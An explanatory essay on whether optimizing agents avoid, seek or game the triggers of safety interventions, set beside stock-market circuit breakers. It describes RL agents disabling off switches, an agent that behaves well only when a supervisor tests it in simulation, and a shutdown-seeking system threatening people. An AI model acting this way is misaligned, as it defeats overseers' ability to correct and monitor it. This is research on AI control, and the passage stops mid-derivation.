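# Can Optimizing Agents Exploit the Triggers of Automatic Safety Interventions?

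## Triggers, fallback control and the ways an agent can respond

An automatic safety intervention is a rule that stops a system, or hands it to a different controller, when a measurement crosses a set threshold. For example, stock exchanges suspend trading when prices fall steeply enough, and a backup controller takes over a robot that is about to leave its safe operating range. A company that runs an AI agent may use a classifier, a program that sorts the agent's proposed actions into allowed and forbidden before they take effect. The measured condition that starts the intervention is its trigger, and whatever takes over is its fallback.

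People and programs subject to such a rule can adapt to it. A trader who knows that trading will halt at a certain price can trade differently as the price approaches that level. A program rewarded for finishing a task may learn to work around a stop as it would any other obstacle.

### Measurement, threshold, fallback

The US market-wide circuit breaker, which halts trading in all listed shares at once, measures how far the S&P 500 index of large US companies has fallen since the previous day's close. Falls of 7, 13 and 20 percent trigger Levels 1, 2 and 3. According to *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, an investor page of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, the fallback for a Level 1 or Level 2 fall before 3:25 p.m. is a 15-minute trading halt. The same fall at or after 3:25 does not halt trading. A Level 3 fall at any time closes the market for the rest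 of the day. According to NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024), the 15 minutes are a minimum, and Levels 1 and 2 can each trigger a halt only once a day. If the index keeps falling after a Level 1 halt, trading therefore does not halt again unless the fall reaches 13 percent.

A fall in an index is easy to compute, but it is only a proxy for what the exchanges fear, a market that runs out of willing buyers. Relying on this proxy has caused problems before. The first thresholds, set in 1988, were drops of 250 and 400 points in the Dow Jones Industrial Average, then 12 and 19 percent. Share prices rose, and by July 1996 the same drops were only 4.5 and 7 percent. Regulators approved higher thresholds of 350 and 550 points in 1997, and both triggered halts on October 27 of that year, after falls that the industry thought too small to justify them. Thresholds of 10, 20 and 30 percent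 replaced them. The "Flash Crash" of May 2010, a sudden 9 percent drop and rebound, fell just short of the lowest threshold, and in 2012 the regulator approved the present levels. Level 1 has triggered halts on four days since, all in March 2020. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing of Amendment* (2022), which recounts this history, made the levels permanent.

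A circuit breaker stops all trading for a time, while a price limit forbids only trades outside a set band. The newest American price limit covers the overnight sessions that the major exchanges scheduled to begin on December 6, 2026 (ABC News, *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday*, 2026). Under the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), the band for most stocks runs from 20 percent below the lower of two evening reference prices to 20 percent above the higher. Hitting the band brings no automatic pause, though the exchange that lists the stock may still call a halt. MarketWatch's *You will soon be able to trade stocks almost all day long* (2026) describes it as "simply a limit, not a halt". The longer trading day also affects the circuit breaker, and MIAX Pearl (2026) is among the exchanges rewriting how trading resumes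 after a Level 3 closure. Daytime trading in single stocks combines the two devices. A band follows each stock's average price over the past five minutes, and if the price stays at the edge for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes. A seller at a price limit can still sell if someone will pay the limit price, but during a halt she cannot sell at any price, so she has more reason to act before a halt.

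A robot cart rolling toward a wall illustrates the machine case. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) describes backup control with two nested sets of states. The larger set holds every state that breaks no safety constraint, which for the cart means every state in which it has not hit the wall. In some of these states a crash is already unavoidable, such as when the cart is moving at full speed just short of the wall. Designers therefore define a smaller set of states from which the system can still keep itself safe. A cart with speed *v* and maximum braking *a* needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop, so its smaller set contains the states in which the wall is at least that far away. With braking of 2 meters per second squared, that distance is 1 meter at 2 meters per second and 4 meters at 4 meters per second.

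A monitor predicts where the cart's next action would take it. If the predicted state lies inside the smaller set, the action goes through. Otherwise the backup controller takes over and, in this example, brakes. Hamilton and colleagues note that the backup is usually worse at the task, so takeovers tend to reduce performance. Engineers call a component that checks and replaces actions this way a safety filter, or run time assurance. Some filters only adjust the action slightly instead of replacing it.

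### Policies, rewards and returns

The cart's ordinary controller may come from reinforcement learning, in which a program, called the agent, improves by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. It chooses actions using a rule called its policy, which is now usually a neural network. The sum of its rewards is its return, and training adjusts the policy to increase the expected return. Most algorithms discount later rewards, multiplying a reward *k* steps ahead by γ^*k*, where γ is a number slightly below one. With γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 percent of its full value. A stop that reduces rewards only in the distant future therefore weighs little against a gain now.

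Maximizing return can give an agent an incentive to disable its own off switch, even if no one intended it. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), from the AI company DeepMind, presents a set of small test worlds, each a grid of at most ten by ten cells. In one, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point for every step, and episodes last at most 100 steps. The direct route crosses a cell that, half the time, freezes the agent in place until the episode ends. The agent can instead take a detour over a button that disables the freezing.

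Suppose the direct route takes 10 steps and the detour adds 4. The direct route then returns 40 if nothing happens and −100 if the agent freezes, for an average of −30. The detour returns 36 every time. Training that raises return will favor pressing the button, although the reward has no term for pressing it.

Learning algorithms also differ in which policy they learn about. An on-policy algorithm evaluates the policy that is choosing the actions during training, including its mistakes. An off-policy algorithm can learn about one policy, typically the best it has found so far, from actions that a different policy chose. A gridworld by Leike and colleagues illustrates the difference. A flask of whisky worth 5 points stands on the way to a gold coin worth 50, and an agent that drinks it moves at random most of the time from then on. An off-policy learner values the state after drinking as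 if it would then walk straight to the gold, so it sees little harm in the flask. An on-policy learner accounts for the random moves and learns to walk around the flask. A safety filter creates a similar split because it too causes action modification, where the action carried out differs from the one the policy chose. An agent's response to action modification depends partly on how its algorithm accounts for that difference.

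### Seeking, avoiding, gaming and dependence

*Seeking* means acting to make the trigger fire more often than it otherwise would. For example, an agent that loses a point at every step and can no longer reach its goal gets a higher return by having itself switched off.

*Avoiding* means acting so that the trigger fires less often, whether by behaving safely or by other means. The cart that slows down early and the gridworld agent that steps on the button both avoid their triggers.

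*Gaming* means changing what the trigger measures without changing the danger it was meant to detect. Leike and colleagues built a simulated garden in which reward depends on how many tomato plants look watered. An agent that puts a bucket over its head sees no dry plants and collects full reward. If a count of dry plants triggered a call to a gardener, the bucket would keep the gardener away while the plants died. Agents often game a measurement to avoid a fallback, but an agent could also raise the measurement to bring on a fallback that it benefits from.

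*Dependence* means performing safely or well only while the intervention is there to correct mistakes. A cart that has always had a backup controller may learn to drive at the wall at full speed, because the backup always brakes. The problem stays hidden until someone removes the backup. Hamilton and colleagues therefore tested each agent they trained with and without the safety filter.

Designers often want an agent to avoid setting off a trigger, so it is hard to interpret a trigger that has stopped firing. The agent may have become safer, or it may have found a bucket or a button. The log of firings looks the same in each case. To tell them apart, someone needs a second measure of the danger that the agent can neither influence nor train on. Leike and colleagues give every gridworld such a measure, a hidden score called the performance function. In the garden, it counts the plants that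 are actually watered. In another world, the agent loses 30 points for taking a shortcut only when a supervisor is present, but the hidden score subtracts the penalty every time. They compare an agent that takes the shortcut only when unsupervised to the diesel cars that ran differently when they detected an emissions test. For those cars, exhaust sampled on an ordinary road would be the independent measure.

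The hidden score is harder to obtain outside a toy world. Leike and colleagues concede that in practice it exists only implicitly, in what the designer would want, and that the designer cannot observe it directly either. Markets have the same problem. Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* reports the view of MIT finance professor Hui Chen that in March 2020 the data showed "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as the index approached its trigger. If Chen is right, the index crossed its trigger when the danger was absent. But that is one expert's reading of the data, and there is no agreed measure of dysfunction to check it against.

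### Exploitation and self-protection

A trigger can also fire more often without anybody wanting it to. A trader who has bet on a halt and sells heavily to bring one about is exploiting the trigger deliberately. But thousands of investors might also sell early because each fears being stuck with shares they cannot sell. Their selling pushes the index toward the threshold, even though every one of them might have preferred no halt. Market participants call this pull the magnet effect. Vereckey reports that Chen and three co-authors derived this pattern from a mathematical model of a market.

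One way to separate the cases is to ask whether the trader would still sell if her own orders could not move the index. A frightened investor would, but a manipulator would have no reason to, because she sells in order to set off the trigger. The magnet effect comes from frightened investors selling together.

A trained agent can come to seek a trigger without anything resembling a plan, because training strengthens whatever behavior raised the return. Whether the agent trips the trigger deliberately therefore depends on whether the firing itself raised the return. For example, a cart may repeatedly trip its backup controller because its shortest route runs along a wall. If it would drive the same route with no backup controller installed, it is not seeking the trigger.

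### The missing comparison

Every study of these effects therefore has to work out what the agent would have done if the trigger had been absent or set at a different point.

The market-wide trading halts of March 2020 show how hard it is to tell from real events whether a halt calms the market. A working group of exchanges and industry advisers found that price quotes grew steadier after the halts, and the New York Stock Exchange concluded that the halts had calmed the market. The SEC agreed that they had done no apparent harm but called the evidence of calming inconclusive. Three of the four halts came at the start of the trading day, so there was almost no earlier trading to compare with. Volatility in US shares is also usually highest at the opening and fades afterwards, even without a halt. The SEC acknowledged in a footnote the more general difficulty that market-wide halts are rare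 and happen when volatility is already high.

Nobody can rerun March 2020 without the circuit-breaker rule, but in a model it is easy to compare a market with and without one. Chen and his co-authors did this, which isolates the breaker's effect exactly if one accepts the model's assumptions about investors. With trained agents, a similar comparison takes only computing time. Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents, with several kinds of safety filter and with none, and repeated each set-up from 10 random starting points because a single training run can give a misleading result.

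### What traders can stand in for

Trading records are still useful because they show how people with real money at stake behave when they can see a published threshold approaching, over decades and under several versions of the rule. If traders change their behavior near the threshold, then a known threshold can affect people's behavior before it is triggered. This effect is unlikely to be limited to traders.

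The records are much less informative about how training changes an agent. The US market-wide breaker has fired on only five days since 1988, so hardly anyone can have learned to trade around it by trial and error. Instead, traders, or the people who write their programs, read the rule and reason ahead. Experience may have played some part, since firms trading on their own account generally took a larger share in the reopening auctions with each successive halt of March 2020. Leike and colleagues, by contrast, trained each of their agents for a million steps. Episodes lasted at most 100 steps, so each agent went through at least 10,000 of them, enough to meet an interruption thousands of times and for training to strengthen any response that increased its reward.

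Traders also share their trigger, whereas a robot's own actions largely determine whether its backup controller takes over. Most traders are too small to move an index alone, and they compete with others who are making the same guesses, so each has to predict what other traders will do as well as when the rule will take effect.

A halt also affects investors and trained agents differently. An investor caught in a halt still owns her shares and bears the risk that their price will change. A trained agent loses only what the reward function takes away, and the designer writes that function, whereas an exchange cannot adjust its traders' payoffs in this way. In the off-switch example, the frozen agent kept losing a point per step. If the losses had stopped when it froze, say after five steps, the direct route would have averaged 17.5 points instead of −30. The button route would still have scored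 higher, at 36, but by a much smaller margin.

Agents built on language models learn from reward during training, and they can also read a rule and reason about it before it has ever fired.

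## Which learning algorithms respond to being interrupted

An agent gains when its trigger fires less often if its expected return from carrying on is higher than its expected return once the fallback takes over. If the fallback's expected return is higher, the agent gains when the trigger fires more often.

With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step gives a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. A fallback that gives 0.5 per step returns 5, so each firing of the trigger reduces the agent's return by 5. Suppose the trigger would fire with probability 0.5, and the agent can act to lower this to 0.1. Doing so raises its expected return by 0.4 × 5 = 2, so the agent benefits if the action itself reduces its return by less than 2. An agent that receives −1 per step instead gains 10 by setting off the trigger, because continuing returns −10 and stopping returns 0. Leike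 and colleagues point out that if shutdown gives a return of 0, an agent is indifferent to it only when its expected future reward is exactly zero.

Elliott Thornley proved a general version of this in 2024, and *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) restates and criticizes the result. Thornley's agent can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to press it. Given six assumptions about the agent's preferences, it reliably prevents the press if it prefers what happens when the button is not pressed, and reliably presses the button if it prefers what happens after a press. One assumption is that the agent cares only about these outcomes, not about whether it has tampered with the button. Thorstad notes that some natural replies to Thornley deny this assumption.

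Thornley's agent has information about what it would lose in a shutdown, but a trained agent may not, because some common learning algorithms leave that information out of the numbers they update.

### Safe interruptibility

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors or 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it rains a person has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors, so it earns nothing. Ignoring the time spent walking out, the outdoor job averages 0.5. The robot therefore learns to stay inside and sort, although its designers wanted the boxes carried in and never meant the shutdowns to be part of the task.

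Their solution models an interruption as a temporary change of policy, so the training record looks as if the agent had chosen to stop. An interruption has three parts. A function *I*(*s*) gives the probability that an interruption should start in state *s*. An interruption policy gives the actions to take instead, such as stepping back from a cliff. A number θ between 0 and 1 caps the chance that the interruption takes effect. In state *s*, the agent therefore follows the interruption policy with probability θ·*I*(*s*) and its own policy the rest of the time.

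An agent is safely interruptible if, for every choice of *I* and interruption policy, there is a schedule for raising θ to 1 under which the agent's own policy still becomes optimal for the task without interruptions. After any number of interruptions, the agent should act as if it will never be interrupted again.

Orseau and Armstrong use a world with two states to show how an agent can fail this test. Here the states are called home and away, and the discount factor is 0.5. Staying home gives a reward of 0.9 per step, for a discounted total of 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8. Leaving gives a reward of 1, followed by 1 for each step spent away, so its discounted total is 2 without interruptions. Interruptions happen only in the away state, where they force an action with a reward of 0. If they take effect at least half the time, the total for leaving is less than 1.75. An agent that maximizes the reward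 it actually receives will then avoid interruptions by staying home.

Q-learning, a standard off-policy algorithm, does not learn to stay home. It keeps a table of Q-values, one for each pair of state and action, which estimate the return from taking that action and acting well afterwards. After action *a* in state *s* brings reward *r* and leads to state *s′*, the algorithm moves *Q*(*s*, *a*) toward

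*r* + γ max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*),

where the maximum runs over all actions *a′* available in *s′*. Sarsa, its on-policy counterpart, moves *Q*(*s*, *a*) toward

*r* + γ *Q*(*s′*, *a′*),

where *a′* is the action that the agent actually takes next.

Under Q-learning, leaving home is worth 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 whether or not interruptions occur. The forced action changes only its own entry in the table, and the update for leaving home uses the highest entry, which belongs to the better action. Sarsa's update uses the value of the forced action instead. Once interruptions always take effect, leaving is worth at most 1 + 0 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5, so Sarsa learns to stay home, which is worth 1.8. Orseau and Armstrong's Safe-Sarsa fixes this by drawing the next action *a′* in the update from the agent's own policy, even if an interruption made the agent do something else.

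The proofs assume a finite world in which the agent can get from any state to any other and tries every action in every state infinitely often. An interruption that always worked could prevent some of those trials, so θ has to start below 1. One schedule that works is θ = 1 − *c*/log *t* after *t* steps. If *c* is 1 and the logarithm is natural, about 7 percent of interruptions still fail after a million steps. That might be acceptable for a robot that gets wet in the rain, but not for one that drives near a cliff. A smaller *c* lowers the failure rate but also slows exploration. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether θ can rise faster.

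They also prove a weaker form of the result for an idealized agent that learns to act well in every deterministic environment a computer could simulate, though no real computer could run such an agent. A very capable learner can therefore still be safely interruptible. They concede that an agent should sometimes plan for interruptions. For example, if a robot goes offline every night at 2 a.m., its owner would want it to put down what it is carrying first.

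### Several learners at once

The guarantee covers only a single learner. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars that learn as they drive along a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars. Bob, in the car behind, never takes over. Even with a small penalty for tailgating, Bob's car can increase its return by following so closely that Adam is afraid to brake. This prevents interruptions to a car it does not control, so Adam can no longer slow down for snow.

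The optimal policy is hard to specify when several agents keep adapting to one another. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore require that each learning update, given the current Q-values, state and actions, not depend on how often interruptions take effect. Q-learners meet this condition if they observe every agent's actions, but not if they observe only their own. In the counterexample for the second case, two agents each pick 0 or 1 and earn a point if they match. Interruptions force the first agent to pick 0 and the second to pick 1. As interruptions take effect more often, the first agent earns a point less often when it picks 0, and it cannot tell that this is because its partner was forced to pick 1.

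The proposed remedy is to signal every agent when an interruption occurs anywhere and to delete those steps from the training data. This works only if interruptions depend on the state and the chosen action, not on the state the action leads to. If a trigger fired on arrival in a particular state, deleting those steps would make that state look unreachable. Real triggers often fire on outcomes, so deletion is riskier than it would seem from the theorem alone.

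### The modified-action model

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend the theory from interruptions to all kinds of action modification. They start with the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule P_S(*s′* | *s*, *a*) that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function *R*(*s*, *a*) and a discount factor γ. They add an action selection function, P_A(*a* | π, *s*), which gives the probability that action *a* takes place in state *s* when the agent's policy is π.

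In an ordinary decision process, P_A equals π(*a* | *s*), the policy's probability for the action. A filter that forbids certain actions sets their probability to zero and scales up the others. Because P_A depends on the whole policy, the model also covers a supervisor who, before letting the agent proceed, checks how it would behave in another situation or examines the activity inside its neural network. Langlois and Everitt call π the virtual policy and the resulting pattern of executed actions the empirical policy.

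An agent can escape modification by steering toward states where the modification constrains it less, for example by hiding from a supervisor or disabling an off switch. Langlois and Everitt say an algorithm has an *adversarial state incentive* if it favors policies that do this. An agent can also escape in the current step by picking an action the filter lets through or by having a policy that looks harmless to an inspector. They say an algorithm that favors such policies has an *adversarial policy incentive*. As an example of the kind of problem they hope to prevent, they mention an earlier agent that learned to defeat a trained action blocker.

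The incentives that arise depend on the algorithm's objective. In an ordinary decision process, the following objectives all lead to optimal policies, but with action modification they lead to different policies.

Reward maximization means choosing the policy that actually collects the highest return. Evolution strategies do this by trying many variants of a policy and moving toward those that score well. The resulting policy is the best one given the modification, so both incentives are present.

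Bellman optimality is the objective of Q-learning, which requires that

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) + γ E[max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*)],

where E denotes the average over possible next states. P_A does not appear in this equation. Its solution is therefore the best policy for the world without modification, and neither incentive is present. Q-learning converges to this solution as long as every action keeps occurring in every state.

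Sarsa's objective replaces the maximum with the value of a particular next action, which can be defined in two ways. One is the virtual policy value, where the next action comes from the agent's own policy π. P_A again drops out, and neither incentive is present. The matching algorithm, which Langlois and Everitt call Virtual Sarsa, uses the same update as Safe-Sarsa.

The empirical policy value draws the next action from P_A, as standard Sarsa does when it learns from the actions that actually occurred. The Q-values then include the effect of later modifications. But the agent still picks the action with the highest Q-value as if that action were certain to happen. It therefore has a state incentive, because it plans around future modifications, but no policy incentive, because it ignores modification of the current action.

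| Objective | Next action used in the update | Algorithm | State incentive | Policy incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximization | None, only the total return | Evolution strategies | Yes | Yes |
| Bellman optimality | The best one in the table | Q-learning | No | No |
| Virtual policy value | One drawn from the agent's own policy | Virtual Sarsa | No | No |
| Empirical policy value | The one that actually occurred | Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |

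The empirical objective sometimes has no solution. Langlois and Everitt give an example in which a supervisor replaces action 3 with a bad action, but only if the policy picks action 3 with certainty. If the policy picks action 3 with any lower probability, action 3 has the highest value, so the agent should pick it with certainty. But then the replacement occurs and action 1 has the higher value, so no policy is stable.

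An algorithm's response to being interrupted depends on whether the executed actions enter its estimate of future value. Leike and colleagues had attributed differences in response to whether an algorithm learns on-policy or off-policy, but Langlois and Everitt reject that explanation. Virtual Sarsa is on-policy, because it evaluates the agent's current policy, yet it converges to the same policy as off-policy Q-learning. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies are also on-policy, but they differ from Virtual Sarsa and from each other.

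The two incentive labels come from influence diagrams, which are graphs of what affects what in a decision. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which Everitt co-wrote, revised the 2021 diagram. The earlier version could be taken to mean that the agent observes the modification before it chooses. In the new version, the agent observes only the state, and training adapts its decision rule to the modification. Kenton and colleagues also found that a diagram of a different system supports opposite conclusions about incentives depending on how it is read, and they count the 2021 analysis among the work that this puts in doubt. Their criticism does not affect the convergence results for Q-learning and the two kinds of Sarsa, because Langlois and Everitt proved those results without the diagrams.

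### A supervisor who tests the agent in simulation

Langlois and Everitt built a small environment, Simulation-Oversight, where the four algorithms can be compared. The agent first chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality. In 10 percent of episodes, the environment switches this choice so that every agent experiences both. The agent can then complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. In simulation, the reward is 0 for honest completion and 1 for the exploit. In reality, the rewards are 2 and 3. Aborting gives a reward of −3 in either case.

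When the agent reaches reality, a supervisor runs its policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor forces the agent to abort. The trigger therefore measures behavior in simulation, even though the danger is an exploit in reality.

The researchers trained each algorithm 100 times for 10 million steps, and every run of a given algorithm reached the same policy. The expected returns below follow from the rewards and the 10 percent swap.

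| Policy | First choice | In simulation | In reality | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Exploit, forced to abort | 0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × 1 = −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit, forced to abort | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−3) = 0.6 |
| Honest policy (no algorithm learned it) | Reality | Complete | Complete | 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8 |
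| Evolution strategies | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7 |

Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa try to exploit the flaw in reality, but the supervisor stops them every time. Both start training with the honest policy because of how the software breaks ties, then move to one that earns 4.4 points less. They never learn to connect the forced aborts with what they do in simulation. Empirical Sarsa learns that going to reality ends badly, so it chooses the simulation, where no supervisor intervenes.

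Evolution strategies find the policy with the highest return. This policy games the trigger by behaving well in the test and exploiting the flaw in reality. They needed far more training data than the other methods to find it.

Langlois and Everitt argue that the agents with the lowest return may be the best ones to have, because they keep setting off a trigger they cannot respond to, which makes the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor. However, these agents never learn to behave well by themselves, and an agent with a return of −2.6 is of little use until someone repairs the reward.

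### One world where ignoring interventions helps and one where it hurts

Langlois and Everitt then ran the same algorithms in adapted versions of Leike and colleagues' two worlds. In the Off-Switch world, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone, while Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled it. In the Whisky-Gold world, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank the whisky, while the other two walked around it. No algorithm behaved as desired in both worlds. The Off-Switch result for Virtual Sarsa is the least certain, because individual runs switched back and forth between the two routes during training. Langlois and Everitt suspect that the fixed learning rate they used in that world caused this.

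The pattern follows from the theory because the model treats the random moves after the whisky as another action modification. An algorithm that ignores modifications therefore ignores both the supervisor's stop and the random moves caused by the whisky. The same would apply to a robot that damages its motors and can no longer do what its policy selects.

A designer can get the right behavior in both worlds by choosing which action to write in the training record. Q-learning ignores the modification if the record holds the action that was executed, but treats it as part of the environment and takes it into account if the record holds the action the agent chose. The designer can therefore record executed actions for the off switch and chosen actions for the whisky. Recording the chosen action works only if the modification depends on the policy's choice in the current state, so it would not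 work in Simulation-Oversight, where the supervisor looks at what the policy does in other states.

Leike and colleagues had already found that which action is recorded matters when they tested Rainbow, a deep version of Q-learning that uses a neural network in place of a table. In the Off-Switch world, the agent tries to move left toward the goal, and the interruption makes it move up into a wall instead. Whether an agent resists its off switch can depend on which of these two actions the programmer stores. With a small change to the program, the record held "up", and Rainbow learned to disregard the interruptions. If the record had held "left", the agent would have learned that moving left often leads nowhere, and the route over the button would have looked better.

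Many deep reinforcement learning programs add up the actual rewards from several steps before relying on an estimate of the rest. Rainbow normally does this, but Leike and colleagues turned the feature off because, with three-step sums, the agent quickly learned to avoid the whisky. Those sums include the consequences of modified actions, so a nominally off-policy algorithm can still respond to interventions.

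### Paying the agent to be indifferent

A designer can also leave the algorithm unchanged and give the agent a reward that makes up for what it loses whenever someone interrupts it, as Armstrong proposed in 2015. In the opening example, carrying on is worth 10 and the fallback 5, so an extra reward of 5 at the moment of the switch makes the two equal in value. The agent then gains nothing by avoiding the trigger or by seeking it.

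Yudkowsky's 2017 wiki entry *Interruptibility* describes a version of interruptibility for learning algorithms, in which the agent updates after an interruption as if it had received exactly the reward it expected. In *Enter the Matrix* (2017), Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison propose moving the interrupted agent into a simulation, where it appears to keep working and earning reward while someone else controls the real machine.

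The main objection is that an indifferent agent has no reason to keep its trigger working. "Corrigibility" (Soares et al., 2015) lists a tendency to repair broken safety measures, such as shutdown buttons, among the things a correctable AI system should have. If an agent gets a return of 10 whether it stops or continues, and repairing the button reduces its return by 0.1, it will leave the button broken. It will also break a working button if that saves a step. In the Off-Switch world, a compensated agent would avoid the button only because reaching it requires a detour. If the button lay on the shortest path, the agent would walk over it and disable the interruption.

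The compensating reward also has to be accurate. If the designer overestimates the agent's expected future return and adds 6, the fallback is worth 11 and the agent gains by seeking the trigger, but if the designer adds 4, the fallback is worth 9 and the agent gains by avoiding it. The right amount depends on the agent's expected future return, which changes from state to state and as the agent learns.

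### Building agents that want to be shut down

Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson, among others, have proposed giving an AI system the goal of being shut down. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) develops a version in which the system's primary goal is to be shut down and its secondary goal is to do useful work if it cannot achieve the first. The system runs inside two nested sandboxes, which are software enclosures that limit what a program can reach, and the shutdown button lies between them. The inner sandbox is deliberately weak, so that any dangerous ability would also be enough to break out of it. For example, if the designers fear unrestricted internet access, they can set up a web page that opens the inner sandbox when anyone visits it, and give the system the page's address.

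A system too weak to reach the shutdown button does its work, while one capable enough to be dangerous reaches the button and switches itself off. Conitzer compares this to a safety valve that opens at a certain pressure. Developers already use tripwires to detect dangerous behavior. A system has a reason to evade them if its goal is to keep running, but to set them off if its goal is to be shut down.

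The main objection is that the system may get itself shut down in a harmful way. Suppose it loses 1 point per step until shutdown, at a discount factor of 0.9. If it reaches the button by the intended route, it takes 20 steps and loses about 8.8 points. If it threatens people until they shut it down, it takes 5 steps and loses about 4.1, so it does better by making the threat. Conitzer notes that the system must not shut itself down by "blowing up the world", and that it might first create other AI systems to make sure it stays off. He suggests making the intended button extremely fast and simple, and the outer sandbox as slow to escape as possible. That helps only if the designers have thought of every dangerous ability and provided a quick way to the button for each one.

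Conitzer also worries that if a system keeps switching itself off, its operators may strengthen the inner sandbox and restart the system until the safety valve no longer opens in time. According to *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent rewarded during training for steps toward shutdown may learn to stay on so that it can keep collecting the reward.

Thornley requires that an agent neither prevent nor cause the pressing of its shutdown button, which rules out this approach. Thorstad drops the ban on causing it, since it may be good for an agent to cause its own shutdown if its actions would otherwise end in catastrophe. He also argues that the technical solutions proposed so far carry a high "safety tax", meaning that they make the system perform worse.

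### From tables to large models

Most of these theorems concern algorithms that store a table with one number for each state and action. Developers who train large language models by reinforcement learning mostly use policy-gradient methods, which have no such table. The model produces a series of actions and receives a return, and training adjusts its weights to make actions followed by high returns more likely. The return reflects any reward lost to the fallback, so if one early action tends to lead to an interruption that lowers the return and another does not, training makes the second more likely.

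This suggests that policy-gradient agents will learn to avoid triggers that reduce their reward, and the little direct evidence supports this. Leike and colleagues trained A2C, a policy-gradient agent, in the Off-Switch world, and it learned to disable the interruption. The agent used a small neural network in a tiny grid, so the experiment is better evidence about the kind of algorithm than about how strong the effect would be in a large model. Orseau and Armstrong wrote in 2016 that it was unclear whether methods that search directly for a good policy could easily be made safely interruptible.

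Langlois and Everitt tested another policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, and found that it fit none of their four objectives. The test was a single choice among three actions with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, with a modification that tends to execute actions to which the policy gives low probability. Q-learning and both kinds of Sarsa always picked the first action and averaged −0.46. Evolution strategies learned to favor the worst action, which the modification usually replaced with a better one, and averaged 0.55. REINFORCE split its choices almost evenly between the first two actions and averaged −0.54, slightly worse than the algorithms that disregard the modification. Langlois and Everitt left a precise account of its behavior to later work. So a policy-gradient method does not always find the policy with the highest return when something modifies its actions, but it does not reliably disregard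 the modification either.

The fixes for tabular algorithms do not transfer easily to REINFORCE. Safe-Sarsa replaces one action in an update with another, but REINFORCE learns from the whole return of an episode that has already happened, and nobody knows what reward the rest of that episode would have produced without the interruption. A designer could estimate the missing reward and add it, but this is a form of compensation and needs the same accuracy.

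Discarding the interrupted episodes is simpler, but Orseau and Armstrong warn that it is likely to introduce its own bias. Suppose a shortcut saves a robot 5 points but leads to an emergency stop in 30 percent of attempts. If the designer discards those episodes, only the successful attempts remain, and the shortcut looks risk-free and 5 points better than the safe route. The robot will learn to take it every time and depend on the emergency stop to catch the failures.

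## Economic models and laboratory tests of trading halts

Several economic models predict that traders who expect a halt will together move the price toward the level that triggers it. Experiments with people trading for money support that prediction only under some conditions.

### Selling early to avoid being locked out

The pressure to trade before a halt is greatest on traders who have to complete a trade by a certain time. *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) showed that a halt rule can make traders place orders early when, without the rule, they would do better to wait. These early orders increase price swings and can deepen an existing fall.

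Suppose a fund has to sell a block of shares today. Selling now would cost it 0.5 percent of the block's value, while selling near the close, when there are more buyers, would cost 0.2 percent. If it waits and a halt prevents the sale, the fund misses a payment and loses 3 percent. If the probability of a halt is *p*, waiting costs 0.2(1 − *p*) + 3*p* percent on average. Once *p* exceeds about 11 percent, this is more than 0.5 percent, so the fund sells now. Its sale moves the price closer to the halt threshold, so *p* rises for the next fund, which may have been willing to wait until then.

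Subrahmanyam also considered a halt that stops trading in both a main market and a smaller satellite market. Traders respond by moving orders to the satellite, so price swings shrink in the main market and grow in the satellite. If the trigger measures only the main market, it registers less volatility while volatility continues in the satellite, as it would if traders were deliberately gaming the trigger.

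*Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, Subrahmanyam's later review for the UK government, describes a 1997 model in which an investor avoids the trigger. She has private information and wants to place one large order before the news spreads, but she fears that the order would set off the breaker, so she places smaller orders instead. Dealers charge more on small orders because they lose money to better-informed traders, and ordinary investors bear the cost. This investor resembles a robot under a safety filter more than the funds do, because whether the trigger fires depends largely on her own action.

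### Volatility and the chance of a halt

The fund's decision depends on *p*, which depends on how far away the threshold is and how much the price is likely to move before the close. If the price is as likely to rise as to fall, a standard result about random walks, the reflection principle, gives the answer. Take any path that touches the threshold and finishes below it. Reflecting the part after the first touch gives an equally likely path that touches the threshold and finishes above it. The chance of touching the threshold is therefore twice the chance of finishing below it:

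P(hit) = 2Φ(−*d*/*s*).

Here *d* is the distance to the threshold, *s* is the remaining volatility (the standard deviation of the price change over the rest of the day), and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

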